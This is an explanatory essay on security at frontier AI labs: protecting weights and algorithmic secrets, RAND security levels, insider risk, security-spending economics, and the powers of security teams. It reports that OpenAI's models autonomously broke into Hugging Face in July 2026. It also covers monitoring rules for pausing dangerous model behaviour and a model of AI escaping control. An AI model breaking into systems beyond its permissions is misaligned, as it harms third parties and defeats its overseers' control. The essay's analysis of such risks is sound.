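# Security against other goals in AI labs: the authority of security teams and the prevention of leaks

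## What do AI labs need to protect, and from whom?

Security in AI labs is the protection of their systems, files and knowledge against theft, sabotage and unauthorised access. It matters most at frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Rivals, criminals and foreign governments want what these labs hold. Protecting it takes stricter access controls, more money and tighter handling of research data. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), summarising Financial Times reporting, notes that all of this could slow a company down in a race with its competitors. A lab therefore has to settle who decides when its security staff want a delay and its researchers or product managers do not.

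### Model weights

An AI lab most needs to protect its models' weights. A language model turns a question into an answer through a very long series of arithmetic operations, and the weights are the numbers that training has set for those operations. There are billions of them, and the CBS News article *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes them as representing the model's knowledge. They are stored in files, which take up terabytes for the largest models, and anyone who copies the files can run the model without its developer.

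The case for guarding model weights above everything else draws heavily on *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, an American non-profit research organisation. The report argues that weights cost far more to produce than to use. Producing them takes computing power, training data and engineering know-how, and the report cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief needs hardware to run the stolen weights, at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word) by RAND's estimate at the time, and knowledge of the model's architecture, which the weights themselves may reveal.

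Those training costs now look small. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). That includes the cost of answering customers' queries, so it is not the cost of a model. But all the research spending, including on failed experiments, goes into producing the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, describes them as the end product of the entire investment. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on disguising weights in the memory of the chips that run them, says that for many companies the trained model is the whole product.

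A thief can also use the model without the lab's safeguards. A lab that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse and close a user's account. Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report, explained in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, that this monitoring no longer helps once someone else runs the model, and that a little further training can remove any refusals the lab built in.

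It is less clear how long stolen weights would stay valuable. Nevo thought a theft might put an attacker years ahead. That looks high for an attacker who can download a good model for free. Some developers publish their models' weights, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped to prepare, put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best of these "open-weight" models on prominent benchmarks. But as Nevo also pointed out, a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its maker has moved on to a better one, and nobody can recall weights that have spread.

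Selling access to a model makes its weights harder to protect, because the lab has to load copies onto many machines, some of them rented and in shared data centres, and leave them there through millions of requests. *CloakLM* deals with this stage rather than training because training tends to happen on purpose-built clusters that a company controls more tightly.

### Algorithmic secrets and ordinary secrets

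Labs also have unpublished knowledge about how to train models. These algorithmic secrets include better training methods, ways to save computing power, and knowledge of which promising ideas failed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that some of them are worth $100 million and are only a few lines of code. He was sure that people were trying to steal them, TechRider reported in *CEO-ul Anthropic susține că spioni din China încearcă să fure „secrete algoritmice”*.

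Such secrets are harder to guard than weights. A file of several terabytes takes time to move, and moving it may set off an alarm. Most people who work with a model also never need to read the file, so a lab can give them software that lets them use the weights without copying them. No such barrier works for an idea. RAND notes that a model's architecture is small enough for an engineer to remember after leaving the company, and that many researchers and engineers need to know it. The same is true of a training method that colleagues have discussed in code reviews, shared documents and chat channels. A lab can limit who hears about the method, but the people it excludes are often those whose work would improve if they knew it.

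Stolen weights give a thief one finished model, while a stolen method helps the thief build the next model and perhaps several after that, if they have the chips and data to use it. RAND's study covered only weights, not code, architecture or training data, so a lab's score on RAND's scale is little evidence of how well it protects its methods.

Labs also have ordinary confidential information, such as launch dates, prices, finances, contracts, and customers' personal data. Losing it can hurt the company, and losing personal data also hurts the customers. But a product plan stops being secret on launch day, and no one can build a frontier model from it. A company that labels everything "confidential" treats a launch date and a training method alike, though losing the training method would do far more harm.

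### What counts as a leak

The word "leak" covers theft, carelessness and deliberate disclosure, which have little in common. In a theft, an outsider breaks in or an employee walks out with the files. Careless leaks happen without anyone meaning harm, through a misconfigured server, a forgotten second copy or a wrong address. RAND's example is the millions of emails meant for the American military, whose internet addresses end in .mil, that went to Mali, whose addresses end in .ml. In deliberate disclosure, an employee tells a journalist, a regulator or an outside evaluator (an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities) something the company wanted to keep secret.

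A rule against one kind of leak easily affects another, because rules apply to conduct, such as opening a document or talking to an outsider, and the conduct can look the same whatever the motive. For example, RAND's list of measures for labs that face state attackers includes classifying the details of a company's weight security as sensitive and barring staff from discussing them outside secure locations. This keeps those details from foreign intelligence services, but it would also stop an engineer from telling a regulator that the defences do not work.

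The same RAND list partly addresses this problem by calling for clear instructions on reporting suspected illegitimate access, including to the FBI if a senior company official is involved. But that exception applies only to suspected theft and doesn't protect an employee who believes the company is misleading the public about its models. Independent evaluation creates a similar difficulty. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, has backed giving evaluators access to labs' internal systems, ProtoThema reported, but wider access means that more people outside the company know things a thief would want.

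### Attackers and security levels

For its report, RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 "attack vectors", or ways of getting closer to a lab's weights. The list has nine categories. Four are ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, misusing someone's credentials, breaking the access-control system, and bypassing it. Four more involve listening in on networks or equipment, entering buildings, compromising suppliers, and bribing, blackmailing or planting staff. The last category is specific to AI and includes flaws in machine-learning software. The methods range from a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a computer to a military takeover. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them, though not necessarily against an AI company.

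RAND then sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and defined a security level (SL) for each. The levels are cumulative, so a lab at SL3 has also done everything in SL1 and SL2.

| Level | Whom it should stop | Who that includes |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyists and untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Skilled individuals, or capable groups with other priorities |
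| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Well-known hacker groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Intelligence agencies that can run over 100 such operations a year |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The handful of targets such a state cares about most |

SL1 keeps out opportunistic attackers. SL3 should stop a criminal gang or a resentful employee, but not a capable intelligence agency. SL5 should stop a major power that has made the lab one of its top targets. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. The Financial Times reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or slightly below SL3.

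An attack's chance of success can depend heavily on who attempts it. For example, an amateur might have less than a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the machine-learning software around a model, and the best-resourced state more than 80 percent, according to the press release that RAND (2024) issued with the report. These figures are rounded expert opinions about a single operation against an average technology company with only basic protection, so they are not the odds against a frontier lab today. The experts agreed fairly well about amateurs and criminals but much less about states. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against everyone, while others said no system could seriously hinder a top state.

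They did agree that insiders are a significant source of risk. In his interview, Nevo gave the example of a chief executive who has 50 employees with full access to the weights and is 98 percent sure of each. The chance that all 50 stay honest is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 0.36, which leaves nearly a two-thirds chance of a leak. The 98 percent is illustrative and the calculation assumes the employees act independently, but it shows why trusting each person is a poor substitute for giving fewer people access. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic's filing for a share sale in October 2026 warns investors about states and insiders, along with people who might get hired under a false identity and employees whom outsiders might pressure for information.

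In May 2024, RAND also picked out measures that it thought labs could complete within a year. It wanted labs to gather all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, cut the number of people with access, and harden the software through which staff use the weights. It also asked them to hire outside teams to attack their defences, build several layers of protection in case one failed, and run programmes against insider threats. Finally, it recommended confidential computing, in which the chip itself keeps data encrypted or sealed off while working on it. RAND said that none of these measures was in wide use at the time.

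### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, although they noted other breaches at leading AI companies, such as an intrusion into Microsoft's email systems. No confirmed case appears to have come to light in the year since. ProtoThema's December 2026 summary describes gaps in the labs' defences but no theft.

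RAND, however, wrote in 2024 that a leading model had already leaked irretrievably at least once, and perhaps twice. Its footnote cites a Meta language model that appeared online in March 2023 and one from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a "leak" in early 2024. The two accounts are consistent only if some leaks are not thefts, and Bengio and colleagues do list leakage and theft as separate ways weights can get out.

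The lack of known thefts of model weights is weak evidence that states haven't stolen any. A spy service that had copied a model would have good reason to use it secretly. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. In the SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019, attackers whom analysts link to Russian intelligence hid a back door in a routine software update that reached 18,000 organisations. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the attackers had undetected access for an estimated 14 months. The lack of known thefts is stronger evidence about criminals, who would probably have tried to sell the weights or demand a ransom, and so would have been easier to notice.

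American officials also complain loudly about distillation, which copies a model's capabilities without a break-in. A developer asks a strong model many questions and trains a weaker one on the answers. The result is an imitation, made without access to the strong model's weights. Labs forbid customers to distill their leading models, and The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* describes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sharing information to detect it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models. RAND counts distillation among its 38 attack vectors, but securing the weights doesn't prevent it, so labs have to identify suspicious customers among the honest ones.

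### Security, safety and the security team

Labs also employ people who work on safety, which means preventing harm from what models do or from what people do with them. A safety researcher might ask whether a model would help a customer make a weapon, while a security engineer asks whether an outsider could steal the model. The two fields overlap because a thief who removes a model's safeguards undoes the safety work, and because models can now carry out attacks themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Hugging Face's account, reported by the German broadcaster DW, an autonomous system of AI agents drove the whole attack. For Hugging Face, this was a security breach. OpenAI lost no secrets, but it had a safety problem because its models had done something they should not have.

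The executive responsible for a company's security is the chief information security officer, or CISO. The CISO's team controls who can open which systems, checks the logs for odd behaviour, vets suppliers, trains staff to recognise an approach from a spy, and leads the response to break-ins. RAND's benchmark for SL3 is a team of at least two dozen people or 5 percent of the company's headcount, whichever is larger. For SL4 it is about 100 people, at least ten of them with first-hand experience of state-backed attackers. Under SL3, security staff must review every change to the code that guards the weights before anyone can make it, which RAND warns may cause significant delay. The SL4 benchmark also includes giving the security team the power to say no to developers, product managers and the company's own leadership.

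## Why might a security team need the power to overrule other teams?

Most specialists in a company only advise. A lawyer, for example, tells an executive what could go wrong with a plan, and the executive weighs that against what the plan would earn. The argument for giving a security team more power than this has four premises. Executives see the gains from speed more easily than the gains from security. One careless team can expose the whole company. A lab cannot undo a theft of its model weights. And much of the harm from a theft falls on people outside the company.

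### The case for a veto

A product team that launches on time gets credit for the new customers and revenue, which everyone can see. A security team succeeds when nothing leaks, but then nobody can tell whether new access controls deterred a spy or there was never a spy. The team therefore struggles to show that a delay it caused was worth it.

The cost of delaying a release for security is much easier to see than the reduction in risk. Dean Ball, a policy analyst quoted by Willison (2026), wrote that labs recoup a significant part of a frontier model's training cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up, and that every week of delay cuts into those months. He was objecting to government limits on releases, but a delay for security has the same effect. A manager who has to weigh a known loss of sales against an unmeasured reduction in risk will often protect the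 sales, even if she cares about security. According to Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, OpenAI put release deadlines ahead of two employees' warnings about how it monitored and secured models during testing.

This bias does more damage because teams in a lab share networks, passwords and code, so one team's risks can affect the others. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters, in a November 2026 report carried by NDTV, that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it holds its weights and much of its most sensitive work elsewhere. According to the same report, employees often modified internal tools, including the closed-off environments where researchers test new models, and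 the changes weren't always checked for security problems. OpenAI says it now reviews these tools regularly. A researcher who alters a tool to save an afternoon gets all of the benefit, but every project that depends on the tool takes on some of the risk.

The same problem arises between companies. The American government badly wanted to protect the F-35, a fighter jet whose designs alone cost more than $50 billion. Despite the government's care, Chinese hackers stole plans for the jet, partly by breaking into less secure firms on the project and moving from there into others. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the non-profit Palisade Research and used to work on security at Anthropic, gives this example in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), a talk published on the Effective Altruism Forum.

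A lab cannot get its weights back once they have spread, and it may have little time to limit the damage, whereas a software company can usually repair a faulty product the following week. Andrew Grotto, a former White House cybersecurity official, pointed out in Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) that someone who steals a chip maker's secrets still has to build the hardware, while a thief can reuse AI code quickly. If a security team wrongly stops a transfer of weights to a new data centre, the lab loses some days, but it may lose the model for good if it wrongly allows the transfer. This is a reason to let someone stop an action before the argument about it is over.

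Finally, a stolen model may hurt people who have nothing to do with the lab. Bengio and colleagues note that a thief does not face the legal, commercial and reputational constraints that push a developer to release a model carefully. If the model were used in a cyberattack, the victims would mostly be neither the lab's customers nor its shareholders. *AI Security Priorities* adds that a foreign adversary could wipe out what may be years of national technological advantage. Economists call harm that falls on people other than those who decide an externality, and a company that weighs only its own gains and losses will leave it out.

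### A worked example

Some invented figures show how much this omission can matter. Suppose a security team proposes a control that would cut the chance of theft from 20 percent to 5 percent but delay a release, at a cost of $200 million. A theft would cost the company $1 billion and society as a whole, including the company, $10 billion.

| Whose losses count | Loss from a theft | Expected loss without the control | Expected loss with it | Saving | Saving minus the $200 million cost |
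|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's | $1 billion | $200 million | $50 million | $150 million | –$50 million |
| Everyone's | $10 billion | $2 billion | $500 million | $1.5 billion | $1.3 billion |

An executive who counts only the company's losses rejects the control, even though its benefits to society would far outweigh its cost. The executive may already understand the risk fully, in which case a better briefing from the security team would not change the decision.

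However, the result is sensitive to how much the company itself would lose from a theft. The control is worth paying for if a theft would cost the company more than $1.33 billion ($200 million divided by 0.15), which is a small loss for a leading lab. CBS News reported that Anthropic's value was expected to top $1 trillion. A theft that lowered that value by 0.2 percent would cost the owners $2 billion, which would justify the control even if they considered only their own interests. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), so the control would cost only about one day's revenue.

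Some thefts would cost a lab very little. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it secretly, the lab would lose no customers, and its investors might never find out. A criminal who sold the model openly would do the company far more harm. The gap between the company's loss and everyone else's is therefore probably widest when the attackers are states, which are also the most expensive to stop.

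### The Gordon-Loeb model

The best-known economic model of security spending is over twenty years old. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a firm should spend on protecting one set of information, such as a customer list or a strategic plan. They used these quantities:

- *L* is the potential loss: the cost of a breach multiplied by the probability that someone attempts one.
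- *v* is the vulnerability: the probability that an attempt succeeds if the firm spends nothing more on security.
- *z* is the extra spending.
- *S(z, v)* is the probability that an attempt succeeds after that spending.

The firm chooses *z* to make the following as large as possible:

[*v* – *S(z, v)*] × *L* – *z*

The net benefit of security spending is the reduction in expected loss minus the money spent. A firm should keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar.

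Gordon and Loeb assumed that each extra dollar spent on security lowers the risk by less than the one before, and that no finite amount eliminates the risk. They also assumed that the firm is risk-neutral, meaning it treats a 1 percent chance of losing $100 million the same as a certain loss of $1 million.

The best amount then depends on how quickly spending reduces risk. Gordon and Loeb analyzed two families of formulas for this, *S* = *v*/(α*z* + 1)^β and *S* = *v*^(α*z* + 1), where α and β describe how productive the spending is. In both families, the best amount never exceeds 1/*e* (about 37 percent) of the firm's expected loss *vL*, and it is often well below that.

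In one of the paper's cases, an attempt is certain to succeed unless the firm spends more on security, the potential loss is $400,000, α is 0.00001 and β is 1. The firm should spend $100,000, or 25 percent of its expected loss. This halves the chance that an attempt succeeds and cuts the expected loss by $200,000. A second $100,000 would lower the chance only from a half to a third and cut the expected loss by about $67,000, which is less than the firm would spend. The best level of spending for the firm therefore still leaves an attacker with a 50 percent chance of success.

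In the second family of formulas, the best choice can be to spend nothing on protecting very vulnerable information. Gordon and Loeb give the example of a firm's plan to sell one of its businesses, which may leak through so many people that guarding it costs more than the protection is worth. An AI lab could reason the same way about a training method that hundreds of its researchers already discuss, even though a leak might do a lot of harm outside the company.

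Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2016) report in *Investing in Cybersecurity* that the mathematicians Marc Lelarge and Yuliy Baryshnikov have since extended the ceiling to a large range of formulas, while Jan Willemson and Kjell Hausken have found cases in which it fails.

Several of the model's original assumptions also fail for a frontier lab. Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophic losses, ignored any advantage from moving first, and assumed no new fixed costs, whereas a lab may have to pay for an entire secure data centre before it gets any benefit. They also did not model conflicts between senior managers and the CISO. So a lab cannot set its security budget by multiplying its expected loss by 0.37. The model is more useful for showing that a rational company deliberately leaves some risk in place, and that the amount depends on whose losses it counts.

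Gordon, Loeb and Zhou describe an extension that applies the ceiling to the combined losses of the company and outsiders. In the worked example, the company's expected loss is $200 million, which gives a ceiling of about $74 million. Society's expected loss is $2 billion, which gives a ceiling of about $736 million. The control costs $200 million, which is far above the company's ceiling but well below society's.

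Firms can also affect each other's risks directly. Lentso (2025), in a thesis at Tallinn University of Technology, extended the model to two connected firms. In the version where their risks add together, each firm spends too little because it can rely on the other's efforts, even when the firms learn from experience. But when attackers choose their targets, labs may spend more than would be best for them together. A spy who finds one lab well guarded may move on to the next, so each lab gains from being a harder target than its neighbour.

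### What a rival changes

Now suppose the company in the worked example has a rival that offers a similar model and does not pay for the control. Some of the company's customers leave for the rival while it waits. If that costs the company another $100 million, the control costs it $300 million in total for the same $150 million benefit. Society does not lose the extra $100 million, because the rival earns it. Competition has made the control look worse to the company, though it is still cheap for society.

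The control also achieves less if only one lab adopts it, because a thief can go to the other. If each lab has an independent 20 percent chance of losing its model, and the control cuts that to 5 percent, the chance that at least one lab loses its model is 36 percent if neither adopts the control, 24 percent if one does, and just under 10 percent if both do. If the thief picks the easier target, acting alone helps even less.

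Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, found a similar pattern in a model of three labs. The danger there is AI escaping human control rather than being stolen, but the labs' incentives are much the same. A disaster at any lab destroys what all of them have at stake, and each lab counts only its own part of that loss when deciding how fast to go. Gan assumes that racing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule that maximised the labs' joint payoff would lengthen this to 69 months. If one lab adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow only partly, and much of the danger remains.

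Gan also separates the effect of the externality from that of the contest to arrive first. The contest explains 65 percent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, and 44 percent when that chance is 25 percent. Both figures average over the order in which Gan removes the two forces. They suggest that even a lab that cared about everyone's losses would still feel pressure to hurry, though they come from a hypothetical scenario and are not forecasts.

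Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, has described this pressure too. He wrote on X that competition is so tense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even to protect themselves from America's greatest adversaries. OpenAI told Reuters that it invests heavily in security and treats it as a matter of national importance. DePue's post is one former employee's reading of executives' motives, and "can't" is too strong, since Reuters also reported that OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August 2026. But that was a month after its models broke into Hugging Face, when the danger had become very visible. Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's filing for a share sale to mean that the company will not slow its development unless the rest of the industry does too.

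Ladish's claim is narrower than DePue's. He argued in February 2024 that labs' own incentives might take them to SL3 on RAND's scale of security levels, and some to SL4, but not to SL5, which is meant to stop the most capable states. He guessed that SL5 would take about a third of a lab's budget, and that labs that paid for it would fall behind those that didn't. The Financial Times' assessment that OpenAI and Anthropic were still at or slightly below SL3 in December 2026 fits this argument, although it could also mean that the work is slow.

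Ladish called his cost estimate rough, and it may now be too high because labs' budgets have grown enormously since 2024. Most of that growth pays for computing power, and the cost of vetting staff or locking down networks need not grow as fast. Still, Anthropic's revenue and 11 percent adjusted operating margin imply costs of about $15 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Even a tenth of that would be $1.5 billion a quarter, which a lab would spend voluntarily only if it expected very large losses from theft.

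### Would a veto block too much?

A security team is also biased, because it gets blamed for a theft but not for a product that arrives late. It therefore has little reason to care how much a control costs. Suppose that a different control in the worked example also cost $200 million but cut the chance of theft only from 20 to 19 percent. It would save society $100 million, half its cost. The security team might insist on it anyway, because the delay would hurt other people, including customers waiting for a useful product and safety researchers, who often need access to the newest models to study them. Gordon and Loeb mention a computer buried in concrete thirty feet underground, which would keep its information safe from theft but also make it unusable.

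An unlimited veto could also make a lab less secure. Engineers who expect a refusal may stop asking for approval, leaving the security team unaware of systems it needs to protect.

Labs also have strong reasons of their own to protect their secrets. *Is Cybersecurity a Public Good*, a paper that uses the financial industry as its case study, argues that private firms would not put so much money and staff into security if they got little in return. This is a good reply to the claim that companies have no incentive to protect themselves, but a weaker one to the externality argument, which is about the controls a company leaves out after it has bought the ones that pay for themselves. Many useful measures are also cheap, and a lab can take some of them without giving anyone a veto. For example, John Carlin, a former Justice Department official, told Axios that AI developers should start by listing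 their confidential data and who has access to it.

Better security might even have a harmful side effect. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, a short forum post about competition between states, argues that better security would give both sides more reason to race, because winning is worth less and losing is less dangerous when the loser can steal the winner's model. Similarly, in Gan's model, if every lab published its discoveries at once, no lab could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the coordinated pace. *AI Security Priorities* argues instead that theft could make races worse. Both effects are plausible and nobody seems to have measured either, so society's $10 billion loss in the worked example could be too high or too low.

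### Which powers the argument supports

If the only problem is that executives overlook the benefits of security, a protected budget and a right of appeal to the chief executive are enough, and the security team does not need a veto. A chief executive who has heard the full case can correct for both a product manager's bias and the security team's.

Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, so it could easily afford more security engineers. But some controls take time no matter how much a lab spends, and a well-funded security team with no power to delay anything would still lose most of the important disputes.

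One team can create risks for all the others, which supports giving the security team a veto, at least over teams below the top of the company. A research manager should not be able to accept a risk on behalf of every other project, and a bigger security budget does not help if the manager can ignore security rules. The chief executive also has a selfish reason to grant the veto, because the company itself would bear the losses that the veto prevents.

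Because a theft is irreversible, there is also a case for letting the security team halt an action first and argue about it afterwards. This applies to steps such as copying weights to a new site or giving a contractor access to them. It does not apply to every breach of a security rule, since a lab can put most of them right later. It also does not justify a permanent block. As Ball points out, a model makes money for only a short period, so a lab cannot fully recover lost time either, and someone senior should review a halt within days.

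The harm to outsiders is potentially the largest, but an ordinary internal veto does little to reduce it. Appealing to the chief executive does not help, because the chief executive faces the calculation in the first row of the table. A veto over the chief executive would help only if the security team took outsiders' losses into account and management could not dismiss the CISO or withdraw the veto when it became expensive. A company acting purely in its owners' interests has little reason to agree to this, and if its rivals do not do the same, it bears the cost while thieves target those rivals instead. The harm to outsiders is therefore a reason for rules that bind every lab.

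## What forms can a security team's authority take?

A lab can give its security team powers ranging from the right to offer advice to the right to bypass the chief executive and take disputes to the board. The table lists six such powers, roughly from weakest to strongest. A team may hold several at once.

| Power | Who can overrule it | How fast it works | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
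| Advice | Anyone who receives it | Depends on when someone asks | People ignore it or ask too late |
| Mandatory review | An executive who grants an exception | Hours to weeks | Reviewers fall behind and stop looking closely |
| Control over access | An executive who orders the team to let someone in | At once | Exceptions and old permissions pile up |
| Right to demand staff or money | The chief executive | Weeks to months | Help arrives late or drifts back to other work |
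| Authority to halt | A senior executive, usually afterwards | Minutes to hours | Staff are afraid to use it |
| Line to the board | The board | Days to weeks | The board knows too little or trusts the chief executive more |

The order is only rough, because a strong power can be slow to use. A security engineer with authority to halt can stop a transfer of weights the same night, while the board may not meet until the following week. The chief executive can cancel the engineer's halt the next morning, but not a decision of the board.

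### Advice and mandatory review

An adviser has to persuade whoever makes the decision. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, is mostly an adviser. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks from its models, the group assesses what a new model can do and whether its safeguards are good enough, then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group, which OpenAI says has no ability to "filibuster".

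Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms, and decides how much to spend on safeguards. A member who objects often might not get a second term. Still, the group is supposed to review every release the policy covers, so a product manager can't avoid a review by not asking for one.

Management can also reorganise its advisers. In August 2026, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the team's duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). This is an AI-generated summary in an incident database, so the details may be unreliable. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework that month, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

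Mandatory review is stronger because a change can't go ahead until a security engineer approves it, so the engineer doesn't have to persuade anyone to wait. RAND's SL3 benchmark requires this review for changes to the code that protects the weights. An executive can still grant an exception, but has to do so openly and take responsibility for it.

The main weakness of mandatory review is that it can fall behind the volume of code. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy CISO, wrote in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that the company's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Its model Claude writes about 80 percent of the code the company adopts. Clinton warned that security reviews become a bottleneck if they don't keep up, citing Amdahl's law, under which the steps you don't speed up limit how fast the whole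 process can get.

Suppose a change takes nine hours to write and one hour to review. If writing becomes eight times as fast and review stays the same, the total falls from ten hours to just over two, and review takes up nearly half of that. Engineers who hardly noticed the review before will see it as their main delay. Reviewers then face pressure to skim, and a review that approves everything is worse than no review, because it leads people to believe that someone checked the change.

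Anthropic removes the bottleneck by having Claude do much of the reviewing as well. The security team's authority then consists of deciding what Claude should look for and which changes still need a human, rather than deciding on most changes itself. The team also has to notice when Claude gets something wrong.

### Access and resources

A security team that controls access decides who can open a file. Software enforces these decisions immediately, without anyone on the team having to step in. An engineer without permission can't copy the weights, however urgent her project is.

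A security team's power over access is weaker if one person can grant access alone, since a thief or an impatient manager then needs to persuade only that person. OpenAI therefore requires several people to approve access to unreleased weights. McKay described this rule in June 2024 in *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, still lists it.

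A second approver adds more protection when the two approvers judge requests independently. If each has an independent 5 percent chance of approving a bad request, both will approve it 0.25 percent of the time, but if the second always follows the first, the chance stays at 5 percent. OpenAI doesn't specify in its governance framework whether any of the approvers must come from the security team. If research managers fill every role, the approval rule makes theft harder but gives the security team no say in the decision.

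Access controls also weaken over time, because people keep their old permissions when they change projects, and a temporary exception for an urgent launch can last for years if nobody is responsible for ending it. These controls give a security team little power over algorithmic secrets that researchers already know.

The right to demand staff or money matters because a security team needs people to exercise all its other powers. A team with ten reviewers and work for thirty will have to approve things it hasn't read. In an ordinary budget round, the CISO asks for money and the executives decide, so the CISO is only advising them. A stronger right would let the security team call on engineers from other teams until they had fixed a serious weakness. Their managers could appeal but not refuse.

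Such demands can be large. *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved 150 product engineers to security in April 2026. But an engineer who has spent years on a chat product won't know how to catch a spy, and she needs time to learn unfamiliar systems. Her old manager will also want her back. A security team can use this power to repair a known weakness over some months, but not to stop something already happening.

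### Authority to halt

Halting work that has already begun immediately leaves expensive chips idle and delays a release, and everyone knows who caused it. If the alarm turns out to be false, the person who stopped the work may look foolish. An engineer may therefore have the authority to halt work but never use it, especially if the rules require her to be sure the alarm is real.

In August 2026, after its models had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI adopted a rule on dangerous behaviour by models during training and testing. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company's monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when it finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If the teams can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.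 Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause as immediate.

OpenAI also aims to issue each alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting the activity. If both limits hold, the work is either cleared or stopped within about an hour of detection. That is much faster than a committee could meet, but software can do a lot in an hour.

OpenAI's rule is most useful when nobody is sure whether a project is dangerous, because it requires the people who want to continue to show that the project is safe, whereas normally someone who wants to stop it has to show that it is dangerous. Suppose an alert goes off at night and the staff on call find an innocent explanation that they only half believe. At most companies, the work would probably continue until someone more senior woke up. At OpenAI it should stop, and the engineer who stops it has some protection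 against blame because she was following a rule.

The security team's own authority under the rule is less clear. The team shares the decision with researchers, who may have spent weeks on the work they would have to interrupt. On a strict reading, one unconvinced security engineer is enough to force a pause, because the teams have then not ruled out a problem. The research team could call the alarm false and carry on if the rule is read more loosely. OpenAI did not specify in its announcement what happens if the teams disagree, who can reverse a pause, or who decides when work restarts. It also wrote that the teams are "expected to" pause, which is weaker than an automatic pause.

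The rule is also narrow, covering only certain training and testing of models at least as capable as Sol, one of OpenAI's models. It doesn't give the security team a general right to stop a project over a security problem such as a contractor having too much access. But an organisation could apply the same principle to leaks by stopping any unexplained transfer of weights until someone explains it.

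Many false alarms would weaken the rule. If staff get an alert every night and it always turns out to be nothing, they will learn to find a reason to dismiss it within half an hour.

### A line to the board

A line to the board gives a CISO someone to turn to when her dispute is with the chief executive. None of the powers described so far helps in that case. RAND's SL4 benchmark includes the power to say no to the company's leadership, but a CISO can hardly use that power if the leadership can fire her for it. With the strongest form of board access, she meets board members regularly without other executives in the room, and the company can't fire her without the board's consent.

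OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee, which became an independent oversight committee in September 2024. Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor, was its first chair after the change, and its members included Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee and the full board can delay a release until OpenAI has dealt with safety concerns. Under the Preparedness Framework, the board can also reverse a leadership decision or order a different course.

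OpenAI has since restructured, and the committee now belongs to the board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which oversees the business. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors the restructuring, points out that the agreements behind it require the business to consider only its mission when making safety and security decisions. Only the Foundation can appoint the business's directors, and it can also remove them. On paper, the committee therefore has far more power over management than the Safety Advisory Group does.

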